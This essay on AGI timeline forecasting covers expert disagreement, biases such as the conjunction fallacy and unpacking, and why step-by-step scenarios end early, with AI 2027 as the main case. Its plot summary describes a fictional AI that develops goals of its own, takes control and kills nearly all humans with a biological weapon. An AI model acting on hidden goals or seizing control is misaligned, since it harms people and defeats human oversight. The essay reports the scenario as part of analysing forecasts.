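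The two groups also seem to differ about the far future. In an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), only 1.7% of the probability fell after 2199. LEAP's median expert puts 20% on after 2100 or never, although this may include the chance that the panel can't agree.

Forecasters with strong track records can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours compares two groups that used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may explain some of the difference, since it led many people to expect AGI sooner.

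### Should disagreement widen everyone's curve?

In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a broad distribution. In his view, anyone with a narrow curve must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see the matter more clearly, even though when two equally capable people disagree, the other person is the one who sees it more clearly half the time. Those peers also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge their evidence and rules of thumb.

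Ord's main example is a set of three curves from 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, who helped found Epoch AI, each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, and the other two expected it considerably later, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a decent forecast. Using only one would ignore dates that the other two forecasters considered likely.

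By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's curve had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier, possibly toward a consensus. But Kokotajlo's November 2026 forecasts with Lifland and colleagues moved earlier again.

The argument depends on averaging probabilities, which suits a case where one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. But if two people have independent evidence about the same date, combining it should make the curve narrower, just as measuring a table twice gives a better estimate than measuring it once. For example, two bell curves based on independent evidence, centred on the same date and each with a standard deviation of three years, would combine into one with a standard deviation of 2.1 years.

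AGI forecasters probably don't have much independent evidence. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) traced how the medians of well-known forecasters changed between 2023 and April 2026. Until 2025, most moved earlier. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the Metaculus community. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People who read the same news and test results tend to change their minds together, so fifteen similar forecasts can contain little more information than two or three.

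When experts rely on the same evidence, their agreement is weaker support for a forecast, but any persistent disagreement is harder to dismiss. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Their disagreement must come from how they interpret the evidence, so more reading may not settle it.

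Forecasters who follow Ord's advice and defer to one another hide their disagreement from anyone who pools their answers. If Ada and Ben each publish the average of their two curves, a survey will show them in perfect agreement, with no trace of their original views. Once each expert has deferred to the others, the group can also end up repeating its own past opinions. One forecaster who replied to Ord said that for this reason he usually publishes probabilities close to his own view, though allowing for other people's opinions would make his curve a bit wider and his median somewhat later. A forecaster can avoid these problems by publishing one curve from before deferring and one from after.

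### Whose opinion deserves more weight

Ord's argument is about peers, and many survey respondents may not be peers. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the gap of about seventy years between ESPAI's dates for tasks and for occupations shows that the typical respondent hadn't thought about the matter enough, and that it would be irresponsible to change one's mind even slightly because of the survey. The commenter said in early 2025 that people who followed AI closely and still expected a long wait tended to give medians of 10 to 20 years.

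Another commenter replied that researchers can know which abilities AI still lacks but be bad at turning that knowledge into a date. On this view, an answer of 20 years or more means something like "major pieces are missing and I don't know how anyone would find them", and an answer under five years means the researcher thinks only engineering remains. If so, the surveys still contain some useful information, but not the reliable dates that a pooled curve needs.

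The researchers' record on dates supports giving them less weight. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it was doing so by 2023 or 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

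It is harder to say who should get the weight instead. Company leaders see the next generation of AI before anyone else, but they gain from hype. Superforecasters have good records of predicting political events a few months or years ahead, but that skill may not carry over to something unprecedented. People who have spent years thinking about AGI are more likely to have started out believing that it was close, as the early median of Müller and Bostrom's AGI conference group suggests. Trusting those who have thought about it the longest would therefore favour early dates even if their thinking had not improved their estimates.

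In an older review, Epoch AI made its weighting explicit by having its team rate the forecasts. Among those based on judgement, the team rated Samotsvety's highest. Among models that considered how AI works, it preferred the one based on biological computation, and among those that didn't, it preferred Davidson's. Readers can at least see such ratings and change them, whereas a survey's weights depend on who replied.

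Unequal weights don't necessarily make the pooled curve narrow. The table shows mixtures that give Ada's and Ben's curves different weights.

| Weight on Ada | Weight on Ben | 10th percentile (years) | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4 | 12.2 | 61 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.3 | 24 | 80 |
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 30 | 90 |

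Someone who thinks Ada is four times as likely as Ben to be right should barely move Ada's median but more than double her 90th percentile. If Ben is instead four times as likely to be right, giving Ada a 20% weight brings his 10th percentile forward from 10 years to about 4. Ada would have to give Ben a weight of less than about 6.5% to keep the combined 90th percentile under 20 years. A weight that low may be fair if Ben answered a survey in two minutes, but it is much harder to defend if he is someone like Cotra or Erdil, who has spent years on the question and still disagrees.

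## How a detailed story distorts a quick probability judgement

If someone names a date for AGI after two minutes' thought and then reads a detailed scenario such as AI 2027, early dates can feel much more likely. Part of this change may be justified, because the scenario can contain facts and arguments the reader hadn't considered. But in experiments going back to the 1970s, people also judged events more likely when a description added details that could only make them less likely.

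### Why details lower the probability

A story is never more probable than the same story with some of its details removed. For any two claims A and B:

```
P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A is true) ≤ P(A)
```

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A scenario adds that spies steal the AI, which the reader thinks has a 40% chance of happening if AGI does arrive by then. The chance of both is 12%. If the scenario also has the government take over the company, and the reader gives that even odds given everything else, the chance of the whole story is 6%. The rule holds whether or not the events affect each other, because every future that fits the long story also fits the short one. (The reader shouldn't conclude that AGI has only a 6% chance of arriving by 2030, since it could also arrive without the theft or the takeover.)

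### The forecasters in Istanbul

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and this suspension would also happen. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood. Each question had two versions, and nobody saw both.

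| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating the average. All three differences were statistically significant, and the forecasters rated the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when it was paired with an invasion.

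Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely a break would be if an invasion happened. That probability is high, and it raises their estimate of both events happening. They think the effect was weaker for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already has a price rise in mind.

If so, a detail has most influence when readers wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In another experiment that supports this, students read about an invented businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, even though this version excludes every other motive. AI scenarios are full of plausible causes that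 few readers would have thought of.

The most famous test describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Out of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Training made it less common, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it in a similar version of the test. Practising doctors also made it when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a very unusual one as more likely than the unusual one alone.

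Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. They also warn that breaking a rule of probability is only the most visible sign of a distorted judgement. A vivid story can make people overestimate how likely an event is without leading them to contradict themselves.

### Picturing an outcome

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining how it could happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

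In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses, so the effect isn't universal. In the election experiment, both groups had imagined something, so the results show that their expectations differed but not which group's expectations had changed.

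Carroll attributes the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event as likely if it is easy to imagine or recall. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how this heuristic misled Americans into judging homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers the researchers checked had carried far more stories about homicide than about stroke.

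The same distortion can affect AGI forecasts. A story in which AI takes over a company's research in 2027 has characters, turning points and a climax, so more people are likely to write or remember it than a story with few memorable scenes, in which AI remains a useful tool until 2060.

### Splitting an outcome into cases

Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, also makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events. In one of their examples, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, although the two mean the same thing.

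*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found the effect in 59 hospital doctors. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain and divided 100% among possible diagnoses. Half of them saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others saw three more named diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

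The same thing could happen to someone filling in a timeline. A form with five rows for dates before 2035 and one row for all later dates would probably lead them to give an earlier forecast than a form that split up the later dates instead.

Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues resembles a timeline forecast even more closely, because it concerned a date. They described to 52 expert physicians a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each about only one period.

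| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only one of these can happen, so the total should be 100%. If researchers asked separate groups about AGI before 2030, in the 2030s, in the 2040s and later, the answers might well exceed 100% by a similar amount. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities for the man in hospital. Among 149 medical students, those asked whether he would survive his stay gave an average of 78%, and those asked whether he would die gave 21%.

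Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, found that considering many scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In scenario exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts' probabilities for competing futures added up to more than 100%. A summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists this as the danger of being open-minded, though the open-minded experts in the book were generally better forecasters. People who can imagine how almost anything might happen may overestimate the probability of each scenario.

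For example, someone might read a convincing account of AGI in 2028 and give arrival before 2030 a 45% chance. A week later, they give 50% to arrival in 2030–2050 after reading an essay on missing ideas, and 30% to a later date or never after reading one on government bans. These add up to 125%, a problem they would not have noticed if they had stopped after the first account. Scaling the estimates down gives 36%, 40% and 24%, which is at least a consistent timeline.

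Unpacking doesn't always push totals above 100%. In one experiment, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. The two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%, perhaps because most people know little about either liquid. Some researchers have also found that unpacking has a weaker effect on judgements about near events than distant ones. If that applies to AGI, a list of possible obstacles could affect estimates for the tail of a timeline more than estimates for the next few years.

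### Causes left off a list

People notice a case when it is mentioned and can forget it otherwise. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six groups of causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the six. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each group. Those who saw a shortened diagram should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report the results, including those of a later test on professional mechanics.

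| Who saw the diagram | "Other" on full version | "Other" on short version | Correct figure for short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short version | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second short version | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first short version | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The correct share for the missing causes is the one given by people who saw the full diagram. Even the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, gave those causes less than half of that share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later investigated the same bias and found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully.

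A scenario that follows one path to AGI in 2027 is like a diagram with most of its branches missing. Readers know that AI progress could stall in ways the story doesn't mention, just as the students knew that ignition problems can stop a car from starting, but they may still give those possibilities too little weight.

The bias can also favour late dates. In a follow-up experiment, students who saw the full diagram thought a car was more likely to fail to start than students who saw a shortened one did. An essay that lists many obstacles to AGI could similarly make a delay seem more likely, particularly if it mentions little that might speed up progress. Lifland and Jurkovic's model at least includes a separate numerical estimate of the delay from anything overlooked.

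### Did people misunderstand the question?

The students who read about Linda may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case they broke no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by changing the description to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share who rated the feminist bank teller as more likely fell, but was still 57%. They also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

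Another possibility is that people have their own idea of what "probable" means. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman let students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence added a green roll to the start of another, so the longer sequence could never be the better bet. But it looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students who could win real money chose it. Betting reduced errors more in the Linda problem, from 85% to 56%.

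Each of the Istanbul forecasters saw only one version of the statement, so they can't have misread the short version by comparing it with the long one. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point and suggests that readers count the details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

This design has its own weakness because it can't show which group's answer to trust. The two answers are inconsistent, but no forecaster contradicted themselves, and the group that read about Poland had been usefully reminded that an invasion could cause a break in relations. If the other group had overlooked that possibility, its 0.14% may have been too low, and the 0.47% wasn't necessarily too high. Relations survived 1983, but that hardly helps, since both groups had thought a break very unlikely.

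The same doubt applies to AI 2027. A reader whose estimated probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 10% to 25% may have been misled by a good story, or may have started too low because they had never thought about AI speeding up its own development.

People might also take a question as a hint. If a researcher asks about a particular disease, a doctor may assume there is a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. The number was plainly arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. A published scenario is different because its authors usually chose the story for a reason, so readers can fairly treat that choice as some evidence of what the authors believe, although not as evidence for every detail.

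### Asking for numbers of cases

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many of these errors disappear when people think about how often something happens instead of how probable it is. Tversky and Kahneman's results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher second number. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. The figure fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

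Tversky and Kahneman think counting people helps because people can more easily see that one group lies inside the other. Their critics think it helps because it makes the question's meaning clearer, in which case the original answers were not really errors of reasoning. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with his attempt to discredit Tversky and Kahneman's findings. The 11% shows that careful wording doesn't remove the error completely, and Tversky and Koehler found that splitting up an outcome still inflates estimates of frequency, though less than estimates of probability.

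A forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which AGI has arrived by 2030, much as dynomight counted hand-drawn lines. This makes it easier to see that futures with both AGI and a theft are a subset of futures with AGI, but the forecaster still has to estimate how many of the 100 contain AGI.

Changing the answer format can also create disagreement. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

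The unpacking effect has appeared among doctors and mechanics, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes it in two groups of intelligence analysts, one of which was using a structured method for comparing hypotheses. AI forecasters are therefore unlikely to be immune.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

An expert survey can have these problems if it offers scenarios as answers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the members of LEAP, its expert panel, three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, which are shortened here.

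- **Slow:** AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and it can plan and book a family holiday. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots in some homes can load a dishwasher.
- **Moderate:** AI falls between the other two.
- **Rapid:** AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

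The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%. One critic objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, and that experts who expected less progress had no way to say so. The critic pointed out that Metaculus users didn't expect household robots of this kind until mid-2032.

One of the survey's authors replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that would best match reality, so an expert who expected almost no progress could choose "slow". The author trusted the panel to understand this. Some respondents had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. But the author accepted that the published summary should have included the words "best matching".

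Those words matter because of the conjunction rule, which says that several things happening together can't be more likely than any one of them. If each scenario stands for every future that resembles it more than the others, the three probabilities can add up to 100%. "A 23% chance that AI writes great novels, outcompetes every engineer and cures cancer" is a much stronger claim, because it requires all of those things to happen.

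By Todd's account, AI's results in mathematics had gone well beyond the slow scenario by October 2026, four years early, so the complaint that the scenario was too ambitious now looks wrong in at least that area. Household robots could still develop more slowly than the scenario describes. A description that specifies a dozen abilities at once is likely to be too fast for some and too slow for others. A separate problem is that the survey had no separate description of a stall in progress. The car experiment suggests that experts would have given a stall more weight if it had been described. The institute apparently never tried that version, and its author noted that longer surveys also make answers worse.

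A second, more damaging criticism was that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first thinks there is a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second thinks there is no chance.

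The two experts might not both write down 23%. The first might reasonably answer 0%, because that is the most likely share. An election forecast has the same ambiguity, since a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The survey's author defended the method as a way to reward accuracy on questions that have no objective answer. The institute nevertheless changed its report in late 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for a probability.

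### An experiment on AI scenarios

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading an AI scenario changes the date people give for AGI. The older results suggest that it would, but they are a poor guide to the size of the change. The events in the Istanbul experiment had chances below 1%, so tripling an estimate changed it by less than a percentage point. Someone who already gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 can't triple that estimate, because the result would exceed 100%.

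A good test would randomly assign people to read AI 2027, an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls, or something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the same three percentiles for AGI's arrival date and the probability that it never arrives. Comparing each story's readers with the unrelated group would show which story had moved its readers, which Carroll's election experiment could not do. Another group could read only the data and arguments behind AI 2027, without the plot. If their dates moved as far as those of the full scenario's readers, the story would have added little. Asking everyone again a few months later would show whether any change lasted after they had forgotten the details.

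## Why a step-by-step scenario ends before its author's median date

A scenario can also mislead readers about what its author believes. It usually ends before the author's median date, even if every step is the author's best guess.

An author writes a scenario by starting from the present and asking what will most likely happen next. The author then treats that event as settled and repeats the question until AGI arrives. An author who always picks the most likely duration for each step leaves out every long delay, although at least one step will probably have one.

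### Adding up the most likely durations

Suppose AGI needs five steps, one after another. Each step's duration independently follows a lognormal curve with a median of 1 year and a log standard deviation, *s*, of 0.8. The most likely duration of a step is about half its median:

```
mode of one step  = median × e^(−s²) = 1 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 0.53 years
sum of five modes = 5 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6 years
```

A scenario that starts in January 2027 and uses these durations reaches AGI in August 2029. To find out how long the five steps really take together, one can simulate them a million times with a few lines of Python:

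```
import numpy as np
steps = np.exp(0.8 * np.random.randn(1_000_000, 5))
total = steps.sum(axis=1)
print(np.median(total), np.mean(total < 2.64))
```

The totals have a median of about 6.3 years, and a histogram of them peaks near 5.4 years. The median arrival date is therefore in spring 2033, and only about 1% of the runs finish as early as the scenario does. Each step has a 21% chance of taking no longer than its most likely duration, but a run matches the scenario's total only if nearly all its steps go quickly. A scenario that used each step's median duration would last 5 years, and more than 70% of the runs would still take longer.

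The durations of real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a shortage of chips or a missing idea could slow several steps. The next table shows the results if the logarithms of the durations are correlated.

| Correlation | Most likely total (years) | Median total (years) | Chance of finishing within 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 6.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 11% |
| Perfect | 2.6 | 5.0 | 21% |

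If the five steps are perfectly correlated, they behave like one long step, so the sum of their modes is also the mode of the total. The scenario then ends on the most likely date. Correlation makes that date less extreme, but it is still well before the median, as the mode is for any lognormal curve.

Rare events disappear from scenarios in a similar way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland imagines that something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a story built only from likely outcomes never includes it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once. Leaving out such surprises tends to make the date too early, because the longest delays far exceed the largest time savings.

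An author can avoid the problem by first choosing an end date from their whole distribution and then fitting the steps to that date. AI 2027 did something close to this, but the distribution changed before it was published.

### The story in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research.

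| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and develops Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research |
| Early 2026 | With AI's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
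| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| Mid-2027 | AI passes the human level |
| Late 2027 | A whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down |
| Around the start of 2028 | AI becomes superintelligent, far better than the best humans at every cognitive task |

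After the vote, the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, robots build more robots, and by 2030 AI controls almost everything. It then kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which turns out to work. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck, but couldn't make one seem realistic. The team included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

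Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they scrapped it and did it all again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They didn't always choose the most likely event. Lifland says they wanted the big developments to be the most likely ones, but also wanted enough strange events for the story to feel real. He now thinks they probably included too few strange events.

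The team itself thought some of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. According to a note in the scenario, the forecast is much less certain after 2026, and the pace of progress during 2027 is roughly a median guess that could be up to about five times too fast or too slow.

### How 2027 became the year

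When work on the scenario began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the team equates with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, was 2027. Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038. By publication, the two medians had moved closer together. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's forecasts. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives the ranges for a superhuman coder, including those of Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the timelines forecast but not on the story.

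| Forecaster, April 2025 | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |

Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 only in February 2025, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real research. At publication, he still gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and 2027 was his most likely year. Moving the story to 2028 would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft without changing its main lessons, so the team kept the 2027 date. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if their models had made 2027 look implausible.

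The team also wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view instead of an average. One of his co-authors later said that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee, although a date between their views would also have been reasonable. Alexander, whose median was later, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

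The early date therefore came mostly from a late change of mind, and at most slightly from adding up modes. Choosing steps as in the five-step example would have produced a date with about a 1% chance by the authors' own estimates, far below Kokotajlo's 40% and Alexander's 20%.

### Reception, and the delay that newspapers reported

AI 2027 reached readers far outside AI research, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended it while noting that "nobody has a crystal ball". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column published the same week as AI 2027, called the story fantastical and noted that the AI tools of the time could barely order a burrito without getting stuck. The scenario had agents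 struggling with much the same errand in mid-2025, so the objection applied more to the speed of later progress than to the starting point.

In late December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new computer model with later dates, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Guardian's story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, contrasted 2027 with the "early 2030s" for AI that can code on its own, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a longer wait, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published. But it gave no earlier median for readers to compare with the new dates.

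The size of the delay depends on which numbers you compare. For forecasts that name only a year, this table uses the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI, old and new | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, old and new | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
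| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Old mode and the newspapers' date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The last row mixes numbers from two people and of two kinds. The date of 2034 came from the default display on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, but the newspapers attributed it to Kokotajlo. It was the result of a single run of the model with every input at its median, not the median of thousands of random runs, which can be quite different. In the five-step example, the single run would give 5 years and the median of the random runs would be 6.3 years.

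The business magazine Inc. wrongly reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, humanity dies out in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to its model had delayed its median date for full coding automation by about three to five years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The project accepted some blame for the confusion because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes. Its website now shows Kokotajlo's settings by default.

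### Was it fair to publish an early date?

The authors were open about their later medians. A footnote on the front page gave them, Kokotajlo mentioned his in interviews, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025, before the January articles, the team added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

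Defenders of the date also argue that people need warning of a serious danger even if it will probably arrive later. If Kokotajlo was right that AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, governments that waited until his median year to prepare might have been too late. A definite date lets others check the forecast and hold its authors to it. One defender compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a job to take six months with delays, but colleagues can more easily follow and criticise a four-month plan that leaves them out.

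Critics reply that far more people see a title than a footnote. One reader who knew about the medians still found it "disingenuous" to use the most likely year, and would have chosen 2029 or 2030. Another expected most people to hear a 10% chance of disaster either as "it won't happen" or as "it will". On that view, publicising an early date mostly moves people from ruling out disaster to treating it as certain. If 2027 then ends without AGI, they may dismiss every other warning about AI, even those from people who never named a year. A more senior critic accused the team of sacrificing credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025.

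This risk was foreseeable, since Kokotajlo's own estimate left about a 60% chance that 2027 would end without AGI. In an otherwise admiring review at the time, one AI safety researcher predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the team had said so more visibly. The team had considered at least one title without a year, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. Kokotajlo liked it, but others persuaded him that the title should include the year. He later said that the team would probably have changed the title if the senior critic had complained before publication.

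A later year would have helped less than the critics suggest. Even Lifland's median, 2031, had by definition about an even chance of passing without AGI. One commenter argued that if AI has obviously transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and that if AI still looks like an ordinary technology by then, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This seems too generous, because two more years of progress could greatly change how the forecast looks. But it suggests the main fault was the missing median, not the choice of year. Adding "our lead author's most likely year; his median is 2028" under the title would have taken almost no effort and given newspapers the right number to compare.

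We don't yet know whether the date will discredit them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues again forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research doesn't show that superintelligence will quickly follow.

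## How far a detailed scenario should move an estimate

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, then reads AI 2027 and feels that 50% is closer to the truth. They distrust the feeling because they know that vivid stories inflate probabilities and that scenarios tend to end early. But returning to 20% would also be a mistake if they learned something from the scenario.

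### What a reader can learn from a scenario

Something is evidence for an early date if a reader is more likely to come across it when AGI is close than when it isn't. In a detailed scenario, the arguments, the data and the author's judgement can all meet this test, but vivid detail can't.

| What the reader gets | Example from AI 2027 | Evidence about the date? |
|---|---|---|
| A new route or argument | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Yes, if the reader had not considered it |
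| Data and model results | METR's measurements of task length, and simulations built on them | Yes, as far as the data and the model are sound |
| The author's informed judgement | Kokotajlo's 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Yes, if people like him tend to be right |
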